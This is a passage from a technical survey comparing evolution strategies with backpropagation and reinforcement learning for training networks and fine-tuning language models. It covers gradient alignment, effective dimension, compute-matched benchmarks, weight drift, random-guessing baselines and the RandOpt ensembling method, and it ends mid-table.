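These bounds describe whole runs on the hardest functions in a class. To understand what happens on a particular network, it helps to split a single ES step into movement along the gradient and movement sideways. Dailey and colleagues do this for the version that uses z-scores. The step is

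Δw = (α/N) Σ Zᵢuᵢ,

where α is the step size and Zᵢ is the z-score of candidate i.

Suppose that the score is a straight slope without noise. Then Zᵢ is simply the component of uᵢ along the gradient:

- Along the gradient, the step averages N values of Zᵢ², each with mean 1. The signal is therefore α, whatever the values of d and N.
- In each sideways direction, the step averages N products with mean 0 and variance 1, which leaves a random movement of about α/√N. Over d − 1 directions, these combine into noise of length α√((d − 1)/N).

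The cosine between the step and the true gradient is thus about

√(N / (N + d)).

With a million parameters and 100 candidates, the step moves 100 units sideways for each unit along the gradient, so its cosine with the gradient is 0.01. Reaching a cosine of 0.71 takes a million candidates. These figures are the best case, because curvature and irregularities in the score weaken the signal and leave the noise almost unchanged.

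### A test on handwritten digits

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured this alignment directly. They used ES to train a network with 3,274,634 parameters on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step they also computed the gradient by backpropagation on the same 50 images and correlated it with the ES gradient estimate. With this many parameters, the correlation is practically the same as the cosine.

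| Candidates per step | Measured correlation | Formula, independent draws | Formula, mirrored pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| about 274,000 | 20% | 28% | 20% |

A mirrored pair explores only one direction, so the last column sets N to half the number of candidates. That column matches both measurements, but the paper describes independent draws and never mentions mirrored pairs.

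Two details suggest that the experiment used mirrored pairs. First, the paper weights perturbations by their raw scores. Unless mirroring or something else removed the shared baseline, the correlation for 10,000 independent draws would then be only about 0.1% with, for example, a loss of 0.1 and a gradient of length 1. Second, the experiment reproduces the method of Salimans and colleagues, who used mirrored pairs.

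Second, the correlation hardly changed during 2,000 steps. Independent draws with the baseline removed would also give a correlation of 3.9% if half the variation in scores were unrelated to the slope, but that share would have had to stay constant while the gradient changed. Mirrored pairs are the likelier explanation, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

With a correlation of only 3.9%, ES reached 96.99% accuracy after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent. ES used 20 million evaluations, while gradient descent used 2,000 gradients, equivalent to about 6,000 evaluations.

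Zhang and colleagues used a substitute for ES that takes less computation, adding random noise to the true gradient. With it, they estimated how strongly ES's gradient estimate must correlate with the true gradient to match gradient descent. When they tuned the substitute to match ES with 10,000 candidates, it reproduced the ES learning curve almost exactly, including its small fluctuations. After 40,000 steps, a correlation of 4% gave 98.39% accuracy and 20% gave 98.99%, compared with 99.11% for gradient descent. The claim that 274,000 candidates match gradient descent therefore comes from this substitute, not from a full ES run.

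A correlation of 20% is not as poor as it sounds, because gradient descent was also using noisy gradients. The gradients that backpropagation computes from two random batches of 50 images have a correlation of only 39%.

### Why 30 candidates can be enough

By the same formula, a correlation of 20% on a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 290 million independent candidates per step. Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a model of this size with 30 candidates, which give a correlation of at most about 0.0065%. Other groups have found populations this small competitive with gradient-based reinforcement learning.

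A low cosine matters only if sideways movement lowers the score. On a straight slope it has no effect, and the expected improvement is the same for 30 candidates as for 30 million. On a curved score, Dailey and colleagues calculate that the expected improvement is approximately

αρ|g| − (α²/2N) tr(Q),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the candidates' scores and their movement along the gradient. The trace, tr(Q), is the sum of the downward curvatures in all d directions. The second term is the cost of moving sideways. Once N is large enough to make this cost small, adding candidates barely improves a step of the same size. Repeated trial steps from saved stages of a Sudoku run confirmed this. The average improvement leveled off at about 30 candidates, although the steps continued to get shorter as N increased.

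The formula also explains when the factor of d applies. Let λ be the largest curvature, and define the effective dimension as

r = tr(Q) / λ.

If all directions curve equally, r equals d, the number of parameters. If 100 directions have the same curvature and the rest are flat, r is 100 regardless of d. With noiseless scores and the best step size, an ES step using N candidates gains roughly N/(N + r) as much as a step along the exact gradient. This fraction is the square of the cosine formula with r in place of d. For r = 100, 30 candidates would achieve about 23% of the exact gradient's gain.

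The effective dimension also governs methods that mutate one candidate and keep the better version. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (Morinaga and Sakuma, 2021) proves that one such method, on quadratic bowls, needs at most on the order of tr(Q)/ℓ evaluations to shrink the distance to the minimum by a constant factor, where tr(Q) is the sum of the curvatures and ℓ is the smallest. Gradient descent needs on the order of λ/ℓ steps, where λ is the largest curvature. If 10 of 1,000 parameters have curvature 1 and the other 990 have curvature 0.01, the trace is 19.9, so the bound is about 2,000 evaluations, compared with about 100 steps for gradient descent. The ratio between them is the effective dimension, tr(Q)/λ, which is about 20 here even though there are 1,000 parameters.

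The evidence on whether language models have such a low effective dimension is mostly indirect. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, a method that uses only two forward passes per step. Classical theory predicted that MeZO would be catastrophically slow, but it performed comparably to backpropagation on multiple tasks while using as little as a twelfth of the memory. The paper attributes this success to adequate pretraining and to prompts that present the task in a suitable form.

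*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that adjusting a small number of combined parameters can work as well as adjusting the whole model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites an extreme case in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through updates to only 13 parameters.

These findings show that good solutions can be reached from the starting point by moving in only a few dimensions. But ES that perturbs every parameter is fast only if the loss is also nearly flat in the remaining directions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, if the curvature in those directions averaged one ten-millionth of the largest curvature, they would add 700 to the effective dimension.

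*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper by Qiyao Liang and colleagues, studies curvature directly. According to *Neural Thickets*, it found that a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward. Cho and Han take an effective rank of about 100 from it, with curvatures that then fall roughly as the inverse square of their position in order of size. They warn that nobody has verified these values for the models and tasks they tested, so the 23% above is only an illustration.

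Dorn and colleagues' theorem implies that gradient-free search over 7 billion parameters needs at least 2.2 billion evaluations on the hardest smooth convex functions. Dailey and colleagues' fine-tuning run used only 15,000, in 500 steps of 30 candidates. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers methods that must succeed on every function in the class. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and has to succeed only on the functions that such models produce.

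### Worse offspring, better parent

Curvature also explains why Dailey and colleagues found that nearly every perturbed model scores worse than its parent, even though the weighted average of these models improves the parent. A perturbed model's score drops by (σ²/2) tr(Q) on average, while the updated parent's score drops by only (α²/2N) tr(Q) from its sideways movement. With their settings (σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and N = 30), the parent's drop is 120 times smaller. Its expected movement along the gradient can still be half as large as a single perturbed model's typical movement in that direction.

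A low effective dimension doesn't prevent the paradox. Dailey and colleagues use a related measure,

r_eff = tr(Q)² / tr(Q²),

which also equals 100 when 100 directions curve equally and the rest are flat. At the best perturbation size, the average candidate falls below the parent by

(√r_eff / 2) × √(1 − ρ²)

standard deviations of the candidates' scores. For r_eff = 100 and a weak signal, that is about five standard deviations, so a candidate that beats its parent should be very rare. The paradox also appeared in a 60,000-parameter image network trained from random weights with 16 candidates per step, so it doesn't depend on pretraining.

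The sideways movement is large compared with the progress. For 7 billion parameters and 30 candidates, each step moves at least 15,000 units sideways for every unit along the gradient. Hoy and colleagues found that the total drift of models fine-tuned with ES matches that of a random walk to within a few percent. The squared distance after T steps is

α²Td/N.

For Dailey and colleagues' settings, this gives a distance of about 170 after 500 steps, or a typical change of 0.002 in each parameter. Movement along the gradient could total at most about 0.25. Random steps partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while steps in a consistent direction grow in proportion to that number. The ratio of total distance to movement along the gradient could therefore fall from 15,000 for a single step to about 700 for the whole run, if the gradient kept pointing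 the same way.

### Ties under pass-or-fail scoring

A small population can also fail because its scores contain no information. If a task marks answers only right or wrong, both members of a mirrored pair may get the same number right, and their difference is then zero. Cho and Han approximate the probability of a tie as

q ≈ 1 / √(4πB p(1 − p)(1 − c)),

where B is the number of questions, p is the model's accuracy and c is the correlation between the two members' correct answers. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula.

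The formula was tested on three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 200 pairs in each of 12 setups. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 16 questions, 19% of pairs tied, and the formula predicts 18.6%. Its average error across the setups was two percentage points. Two to five pairs were enough for a 95% chance that at least one would not tie. Very easy or very hard questions produce more ties because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

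Ties therefore don't explain why many experiments use 30 candidates, though Cho and Han suggest that z-scores may be part of the reason.

For continuous scores, they also prove that the number of pairs per step matters little if the total is fixed. Thirty steps with one pair each produce the same average movement and random drift as one step with 30 pairs and a learning rate 30 times larger, as long as the slope stays roughly constant. Population size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a run needs. Dailey and colleagues used only 30 candidates per step, but they ran 500 steps and scored each candidate on 800 problems, which required 12 million answers.

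## Train the same networks by evolution and by backpropagation at equal compute

Whether 12 million answers is a lot for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model depends on what backpropagation would need for the same job. In direct comparisons, ES often matches gradient-based methods for a broadly similar amount of computation when the feedback is a reward, but it needs thousands of times as much when backpropagation can learn from the correct answers directly.

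### What to hold equal and what to report

In a fair comparison, both methods start from the same network and initial weights, use the same data, and get equal tuning effort. The results list operations, samples, sequential steps, elapsed time and memory separately, because leaving one out can make either method look better than it is.

Elapsed time depends on the time spent fetching numbers from memory as well as on the number of operations. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* gives the figures for the H100, a GPU widely used in AI, which can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Ordinary ES gives each candidate its own full set of weights. If each candidate processes a single input, the GPU uses each weight only once and performs less than one operation per byte, so it is idle most of the time. EGGROLL uses compact perturbations that let all the candidates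 share the original weights. It trains billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES, with almost the same number of operations.

Memory limits can make a training run impossible. Adam stores two running averages per parameter. For a model with 14 billion parameters, these take up 112 gigabytes at 32 bits each, in addition to the weights and gradients. The EGGROLL paper reports that GRPO was infeasible at this size for that reason. EGGROLL trained the model in 12 hours on 32 GPUs and raised its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%.

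Samples need a separate count because some require a robot trial or a person's rating as well as computation. The number of sequential steps limits how much time extra machines can save.

Tuning effort is harder to report because papers seldom include failed runs. The version of each method also matters. With the same running time and an 8-billion-parameter model, Kaya and Hashemi's one-evaluation variant of EGGROLL scored 14.1 percentage points higher than the original on grade-school math problems. That gap between two versions of ES is larger than many published gaps between ES and competing methods.

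### Early comparisons

Gregory Morse and Kenneth Stanley made an influential early comparison in *Simple Evolutionary Optimization Can Rival Stochastic Gradient Descent in Neural Networks* (2016). Evolutionary algorithms had usually scored every candidate on the whole training set, which is too slow when the set is large. Morse and Stanley scored each generation on only a few examples, as gradient descent does, and let offspring inherit part of their parents' scores to reduce the noise from using so few examples. On networks with a little over 1,000 weights, this simple algorithm was competitive with RMSProp, a gradient method that adjusts the step size for each weight.

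In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Felipe Such, Vashisht Madhavan and colleagues trained networks of over four million weights with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm used only mutation, without recombining networks or estimating a gradient, and was competitive with gradient-based reinforcement learning on Atari games. Salimans and colleagues ran their Atari experiments the same year. Both groups succeeded in reinforcement learning, where the gradient-based methods also had to learn from scores.

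### Handwritten digits

Supervised learning is a harder test for evolution, because backpropagation can use the correct labels. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports an unusually long run of this kind, from experiments for a 2023 master's thesis. Weight perturbation is essentially ES with one candidate per update and the unperturbed network's loss on the same batch of images as the baseline.

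The network had one hidden layer of 100 units and about 79,500 parameters. After 450,000 updates, weight perturbation reached about 96.8% accuracy with batches of 4,000 images and 97.0% with 10,000. Backpropagation peaked at 97.5% to 98% early in training.

The difference in computation is much larger. At 4,000 images per update, weight perturbation went through the training set 30,000 times, with two forward passes per image. In a separate run, backpropagation reached 97.4% accuracy after going through it ten times, with computation equal to about three forward passes per image. Weight perturbation therefore used about 2,000 times as much computation and still reached slightly lower accuracy.

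Comparing the methods after equal numbers of updates would reverse the ranking. When Inoue continued backpropagation for all 450,000 updates, its accuracy fell to about 94%, well below that of weight perturbation. Inoue doesn't count this as a win for weight perturbation, because the run was far longer than anyone would recommend for backpropagation. A fair protocol stops each method when it performs best on separate validation data.

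Inoue also reports that weight perturbation reached 90.2% after only ten passes through the training set. With batches of 2,000, that is 300 updates, which is hard to reconcile with the longer runs, where 50,000 updates with batches of 1,000 reached only 92% to 93%. Better-tuned settings might explain part of the difference.

Networks with five hidden layers were less stable. Their accuracy rose and then collapsed with batches of 4,000 images, but reached about 93% with batches of 10,000. Lower learning rates and averaging over several perturbations helped, but none of these deeper networks matched those trained by backpropagation.

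### Pretraining a language model

The largest supervised test of ES is an EGGROLL experiment that trained a small language model from scratch to predict text one byte at a time. The network is recurrent, so it reads the text in order and carries a fixed-size summary from each byte to the next. Its weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and it has no activation functions because clipping results to this range makes it nonlinear enough. Backpropagation doesn't work directly on such a network because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere.

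With the largest population, 1,048,576 candidates, each update works as follows:

1. The program draws 524,288 perturbations and forms a mirrored pair of candidates from each.
2. Both members of a pair read the same 100 bytes from one of 16 text sequences. The program records only which member predicted the text better, as +1 or −1, or 0 for a tie.
3. These results act as votes to raise or lower each weight. If the total for a weight passes a threshold, the weight moves by one.

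A result with three possible values carries at most 1.58 bits, so an update can use at most about 831,000 bits of information about the network's 4.86 million weights. The cosine formula for independent directions limits the cosine between the estimated and true gradients to about 0.31, or about 0.0005 with a single pair. A population of two did much worse on the same data, so training from scratch seems to need far more candidates than the 30 that can be enough for fine-tuning.

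The best EGGROLL run reached 3.40 bits per byte on test text, while a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) trained by backpropagation reached 3.58. Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode the next byte using the model's predictions. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes scores 8, and large language models score below 1 on ordinary English, so neither network had learned much.

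Both networks had six layers of width 256, so they had roughly the same number of parameters, and both used batches of 16 sequences. The comparison of work per update below assumes that the Transformer also read 100 bytes per sequence.

| Per update | EGGROLL | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Network | recurrent, 8-bit integers | Transformer, 32-bit floating point |
| Distinct bytes of text | 1,600 | 1,600 |
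| Bytes processed, counting repeats | 105 million | 1,600 |
| Operations per parameter per byte | 2 | 6 |
| Total operations | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ |

EGGROLL therefore needs about 22,000 times as many operations per update. According to *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, it took only about 180 times as many GPU-hours, probably because 16 short sequences leave most of a GPU idle and 8-bit integer arithmetic is the fastest kind the chip offers.

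The result is therefore not a win at equal compute. The paper presents it as a way to use extra computation when data are limited, but even then, backpropagation could have used that computation to train a larger network or go over the data more often. The baseline may also be weak, because it used stochastic gradient descent, and Transformers usually learn faster with Adam. The different architectures make it impossible to tell how much of the 0.18-bit difference comes from the optimizer. A better test would be to train a floating-point version of the recurrent network with Adam, or the Transformer with EGGROLL.

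The comparison among population sizes is much cleaner, because the network and data stay the same. Larger populations did better, but only with enough text to distinguish the candidates. With four sequences per update, about a million candidates did no better than 262,144. A population of N candidates needed about N/4,096 sequences to get close to its best result. For the largest population, that is 256 sequences, 16 times as many as in the main run.

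### Fine-tuning with rewards

ES does much better when the feedback is a reward. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to fine-tune all the parameters of seven language models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. At each of 500 steps, they tested 30 candidates on 200 training problems, which came to 3 million answers in total. They stopped the reinforcement learning runs after the same number of answers.

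In the first version of the paper, ES raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while GRPO reached at most 32.5%. The latest version adds baselines from VERL, a widely used reinforcement learning library, and the best of them reached 43.8%. ES still leads on all seven models, but the new baselines cut its average lead over the best alternative from 14 points to 7, so half of the apparent advantage came from the choice of reinforcement learning software.

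Qiu and colleagues also used one ES setting for every model but tried four settings per model for the older reinforcement learning baselines, which favored those baselines. The VERL runs, which include the strongest baselines on most models, used the library's standard settings, so tuning them might narrow the gap further. But matching the number of answers gives reinforcement learning more compute, since GRPO needs three to four times as many operations per answer as ES.

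Qiu and colleagues found that, on standard mathematics benchmarks, ES was competitive with published models trained by reinforcement learning but not clearly better. Some of those models were also trained on different data.

The EGGROLL paper matched hardware and time instead. On a single GPU, EGGROLL raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO. In the same time, EGGROLL generated about 633,000 answers and GRPO about 59,000, because the GPU could fit 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO. The model was RWKV-7, a recurrent network that needs little memory for each answer, which lets many run at once. On Transformers, EGGROLL did about as well as GRPO.

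Hoy and colleagues report enough detail to compare accuracy with several kinds of cost. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on four tasks.

| | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
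| Updates per task | | 80 | 100 | 300 |
| Answers generated per task | | 40,320 | 600,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Operations, relative to GRPO | | 1 | 3.7 | 11.2 |

After 300 steps, ES was ahead of GRPO on every task, but it had generated 45 times as many answers and used 11 times as many operations. With the same number of operations as GRPO, ES could have run only about 27 steps. The experiment therefore shows that ES can reach similar accuracy, but not that it is more efficient.

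One advantage of ES is that its results vary less from run to run. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on the tasks one after another, accuracy right after the chemistry stage had a standard deviation across three random seeds of 1.0 point for ES and 7.3 points for GRPO. Qiu and colleagues also found less variation with ES when they trained a model to give shorter answers. A method that varies less needs fewer repeat runs, and those runs count as tuning effort.

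### Similar accuracy, different weights

Models with similar scores can have very different weights. Hoy and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the weights from their starting point. After one task, the distance was 87.3 for ES and 1.0 for GRPO. After four tasks, it was 173.0 for ES and 1.8 for GRPO. Over the four stages, ES moved the weights between 87 and 107 times as far as GRPO did.

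These numbers almost exactly match the random-walk formula, which gives the squared distance as α²Td/N. With a step size α of 0.00075, 100 steps (T) per task, about 4.02 billion parameters (d) and 30 candidates (N), the predicted distance is 86.8 after one task and 173.7 after four. Nearly all of the movement is therefore random drift in directions that hardly affect the task. GRPO left about 88% of the weights virtually unchanged, while ES changed nearly all of them. Models on the straight line between the two solutions still performed about as well as the endpoints, and sometimes better.

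Drift that is harmless for one task can still damage other abilities. Hoy and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how much training on one task changed a model's distribution of answers on the other three. With ES, the average change on those three tasks was 53% as large as on the trained task, compared with 23% for GRPO, though both figures varied widely between seeds. On a broad knowledge test, ES lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while GRPO raised it slightly to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, scores rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO.

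Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, also found that ES gains came with significant loss of earlier abilities. They attribute the loss to weight changes that are far larger and less sparse than those of GRPO. Supporting this explanation, Hoy and colleagues found that moving a model's weights in a random direction damaged its other abilities about as much as moving them the same distance in the ES direction.

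Qiu and colleagues reported the opposite for their short-answer task, where ES changed the model's answers less than GRPO did for a similar reward. The two findings are compatible because ES also changed the answers slightly less than GRPO on the first task in Hoy and colleagues' experiments, when they measured the change on that task alone. The extra drift appeared on other tasks and grew as training continued.

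Reducing the drift takes more evaluations. Suppose that progress on the task depends on the step size times the number of steps, αT, and hold that product at some value c. The squared drift is then

α²Td/N = c²d/(TN),

where TN is the total number of candidates. More steps with a smaller step size and more candidates per step therefore help equally. But making the drift as small as GRPO's movement after one task, a reduction by a factor of 87, would take about 7,600 times as many candidates. A penalty for moving away from the original weights might achieve some of this reduction with less computation.

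### Why evolution does better with rewards than with labels

In supervised learning, backpropagation computes the exact gradient of the loss on each batch. Reinforcement learning has no such gradient, because the reward comes from a game or an answer checker whose derivatives are unavailable. GRPO and similar methods have to estimate how the expected reward changes. In its basic form, the estimate uses

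∇E[R] = E[R × Σ ∇ log p(aₜ)],

where R is the reward, aₜ is the token the model chose at position t, and p(aₜ) is the probability it gave that token. Backpropagation computes each ∇ log p(aₜ) exactly, but R is a single number that multiplies the whole sum. The ES estimate has the same form, with the random perturbation in place of the sum. Both methods try something at random and weight its direction by a score. When an answer has 1,000 tokens and the checker marks it only right or wrong, each method gets at most one bit per answer.

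A label provides much more information than a reward. If a network guesses at random which of ten digits an image shows, the correct label supplies 3.3 bits, while being told whether the guess was right supplies 0.47 bits on average. In supervised learning on a text of 1,000 tokens, every position has a correct answer. ES reduces these answers to one score per candidate, so it loses far more information than it does when the feedback is only a reward.

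The length of the answer also matters, because reinforcement learning adds noise at every token, while ES adds it only once per answer. Anirudh Vemula, Wen Sun and Drew Bagnell found in a 2019 analysis, cited by Qiu and colleagues, that the number of samples needed to explore parameters grows with the square of the number of parameters. The number needed to explore actions grows with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the number of steps.

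If we ignore constants and assume one action dimension, the two methods are equally efficient when the number of parameters is the square of the number of steps. For a 1,024-token answer, that is about a million parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model is far above this threshold, but an effective dimension in the hundreds would be far below it. A low effective dimension may therefore explain why ES can compete in fine-tuning large models.

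Qiu and colleagues propose another reason, that the reward changes abruptly as the weights change and ES smooths it, but they say this hypothesis still needs direct evidence. Comparing ES and GRPO on tasks that differ only in the number of steps before the reward could test the effect of length. If noise from the actions is what limits GRPO, ES should do better relative to GRPO as the tasks get longer, and worse when the checker also rewards intermediate steps.

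## Use random guessing as the baseline

When two optimizers do equally well on a task, the task may have been so easy that almost any search would have solved it. Random guessing tests for this. An experimenter draws random weights for a network, checks whether the network passes, and repeats with new weights until it does. If that takes few guesses, the architecture or the starting weights account for most of the success, and passing the benchmark is weak evidence that any optimizer works well.

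### How many guesses a task takes

If a share p of all weight settings passes, finding one takes 1/p random guesses on average. About 37% of searches still have no solution after 1/p guesses, and reaching a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p. The number of parameters affects these figures only if it changes p.

Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, tried random guessing on problems that other researchers had used to compare training methods for recurrent networks. Each problem requires a network to read a long sequence and then classify it. They drew weights uniformly between −100 and 100 until a network classified all 100 training sequences correctly. The networks they found this way also classified at least 99% of new sequences correctly.

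| Task | Average guesses | Outcome bits |
|---|---|---|
| Remember which of two signals came first | 6 | 2.6 |
| Tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even, best wiring | 250 | 8.0 |
| The same, one hidden unit | 2,906 | 11.5 |
| The same, one hidden unit and noisy inputs | 41,400 | 15.3 |
| Recognize and remember a pattern of three numbers | 68,000 | 16.1 |

Earlier methods had taken about 1,600 trials on the first task, which has only three free parameters. Almost any values with the right signs solve it. The comparison is rough, because one guess can require up to 100 sequences and some of the earlier figures are counts of single sequences. But six guesses use at most 600 sequences, so guessing is faster by either count.

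On the odd-or-even task, wiring mattered more than size. Networks with ten hidden units took 2,797 guesses, about as many as networks with one. Removing each hidden unit's connection to itself cut the guesses to 250, a gain of 3.5 bits before any training. Tossing a coin for each training sequence would get all 100 right once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, so the best wiring supplied about 92 bits of active information relative to that baseline.

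Guessing fails when a solution needs many particular weights or very precise ones. Schmidhuber and colleagues recommended it as a first check on any new benchmark, not as a training method. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) had already used it that way in *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*. They showed that guessing beat several published algorithms on the problems used to promote them, then tested their own network, LSTM, on a problem that guessing couldn't solve quickly.

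Some methods with "random search" in their name do more than guess. A well-known example is the method in Mania, Guy and Recht's 2018 paper *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. It estimates a gradient from the scores of random perturbations, takes a step and repeats, so it is closely related to ES. In true guessing, no guess depends on the score of an earlier one, so this method's success on a task is not evidence that guessing would solve it.

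### Whether guessed networks generalize

Random guessing can also help show whether gradient descent finds better solutions or only finds them faster. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the training examples, but some of them do badly on new ones. If networks with guessed weights that fit the training examples do as well on new examples as trained networks, the architecture accounts for the generalization and gradient descent only adds speed.

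Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as random guessing would, counting only the guesses that fit the data. Peleg and Hein object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) that the approximation behind this argument requires infinitely wide networks.

Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested random guessing directly by drawing weights for small image networks uniformly between −1 and 1 and keeping the networks that classified every training image correctly. These networks made about as many errors on new images as trained networks whose loss, adjusted for the size of the weights, was similar. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions that generalize occupy far more of weight space than solutions that don't. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which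 estimates related volumes for trained networks, notes that the tasks in the 2023 study were very simple.

Random guessing can only be expected to solve small tasks. Random yes-or-no answers are right for all of 16 images once in 65,536 tries on average, and for all of 32 images once in 4.3 billion.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, using 2,000 guessed networks and 2,000 trained ones. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, the trained networks averaged 83.6% on new images and the guessed ones 82.8%. With standard starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while the guessed networks' accuracy hardly changed. The apparent tie came from a poorly tuned gradient method. Chiang and colleagues' starting weights were large and produced large outputs, so the loss was already low once a network fit the training labels. The gradients then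 became tiny and training practically stopped. Guessing is unaffected because rescaling a layer of these networks never changes which class they choose.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 600 images in ten classes, far too many for random guessing. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They estimated how many networks there are at each level of accuracy with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that avoids levels it has already visited often. The longest runs took 969 million steps per walker.

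Pakman and colleagues tested their basic network on handwritten digits. Among networks that fit 30 training images, the most common accuracy was 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%, so the gap fell from about 30 percentage points to 13.5. The gap also shrank for the other two architectures and on pictures of clothing, which they take as a sign that architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

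With more data, the ratio of error rates rose on the digits and fell on the clothing pictures. On the digits, random solutions made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. So gradient descent's advantage in generalization shrinks with more data by both measures on the clothing pictures, but only in percentage points on the digits.

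The effect of network size is also unsettled. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network, guessed solutions generalize worse as width increases and better as depth increases. Peleg and Hein had found that for image networks found by guessing, extra depth worsened generalization and extra width made little difference.

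### Guessing near a pretrained model

Nobody could guess a language model's weights from scratch, but guessing small changes to an existing model is another matter. *Neural Thickets* tests a method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and add small random noise to all the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on the same 200 questions.
3. Keep the best 50 and let them vote on each new question.

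ES samples candidates the same way RandOpt does. As *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) explains, ES combines all the scores into one step, while RandOpt keeps the best copies unchanged.

The method can work only if good copies are common. *Neural Thickets* defines solution density as

δ(m) = P(s(w + σu) ≥ s(w) + m),

the chance that a perturbation raises the score s by at least m. For the Qwen2.5 family, the share of copies that at least matched the original on grade-school math rose from 0% with half a billion parameters to 64% with 32 billion. On Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, it rose from 8% to 60%. Matching the original is a low bar, but the share of copies that gained five points also rose with model size. The copies tended to be specialists, and those that did best on one task often did worse on others.

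The table compares RandOpt with GRPO, ES and PPO, an older gradient-based reinforcement learning method. The row for the single best copy comes from *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026).

| Accuracy | Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | Qwen2.5 3B, school math | OLMo 3 7B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% | 79.8% | 64.8% |
| PPO | 35.3% | 83.1% | 69.0% |
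| GRPO | 32.6% | 83.2% | 68.5% |
| ES | 55.6% | 85.8% | 71.0% |
| RandOpt, single best copy | 10.4% | 81.4% | 74.4% |
| RandOpt, best 50 voting | 58.4% | 87.1% | 85.0% |
| ES, 50 answers voting | 61.9% | 87.9% | 75.6% |

RandOpt doesn't win everywhere. On chemistry questions, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 42.3% with RandOpt and between 44.7% and 52.9% with the other three methods.

*Neural Thickets* describes the number of training operations as equal across methods, but under the settings it lists, the numbers are only roughly equal. By its formulas, and assuming answers of equal length, PPO used about half as many operations as RandOpt. GRPO used either 0.8 or 6.6 times as many as RandOpt, depending on whether GRPO's batch size counts answers or questions.

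The larger imbalance comes after training, because RandOpt generates 50 answers to every question instead of one. The search generated a million answers, and the extra answers would exceed that number after about 20,000 questions from users. Fine-tuning one model on the answers of the best 50 removes the need for extra answers and keeps most of the gain (84.3% instead of 87.1% on school math for the 3-billion-parameter model), but this uses backpropagation.

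### How much of the gain comes from voting

The single best copy does poorly. Across the 25 model-task combinations that Zhang, Yang and Kasneci report, it gains 1.6 points on average over the original model, while a vote among 50 copies gains 14.4. Yoshihara and Hamade (2026), in *Modular Norm RandOpt*, found the same weakness in an improved version that scales the noise to each part of the network. On Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best single guess reached 16.2% and ES reached 35.7%, each with about 3,000 evaluations. A vote among 25 copies reached 38.4% with only 100 guesses.

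A fair control therefore has the original model answer each question 50 times, with some randomness, and takes a vote among those answers too. *Neural Thickets* included this control and found it much weaker than RandOpt, at 12.8% on Countdown for the 3-billion-parameter model. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, October 2026) reran this control and got 56.1%.

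They also tested a version of RandOpt that leaves the weights unchanged. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Each "copy" is the same model with a random number added to each token's score, and these numbers stay the same for every question. Selection and voting work as before.

| Countdown accuracy | Original model | Perturbed weights, 50 voting | Perturbed output scores, 50 voting | Original model, 50 answers voting |
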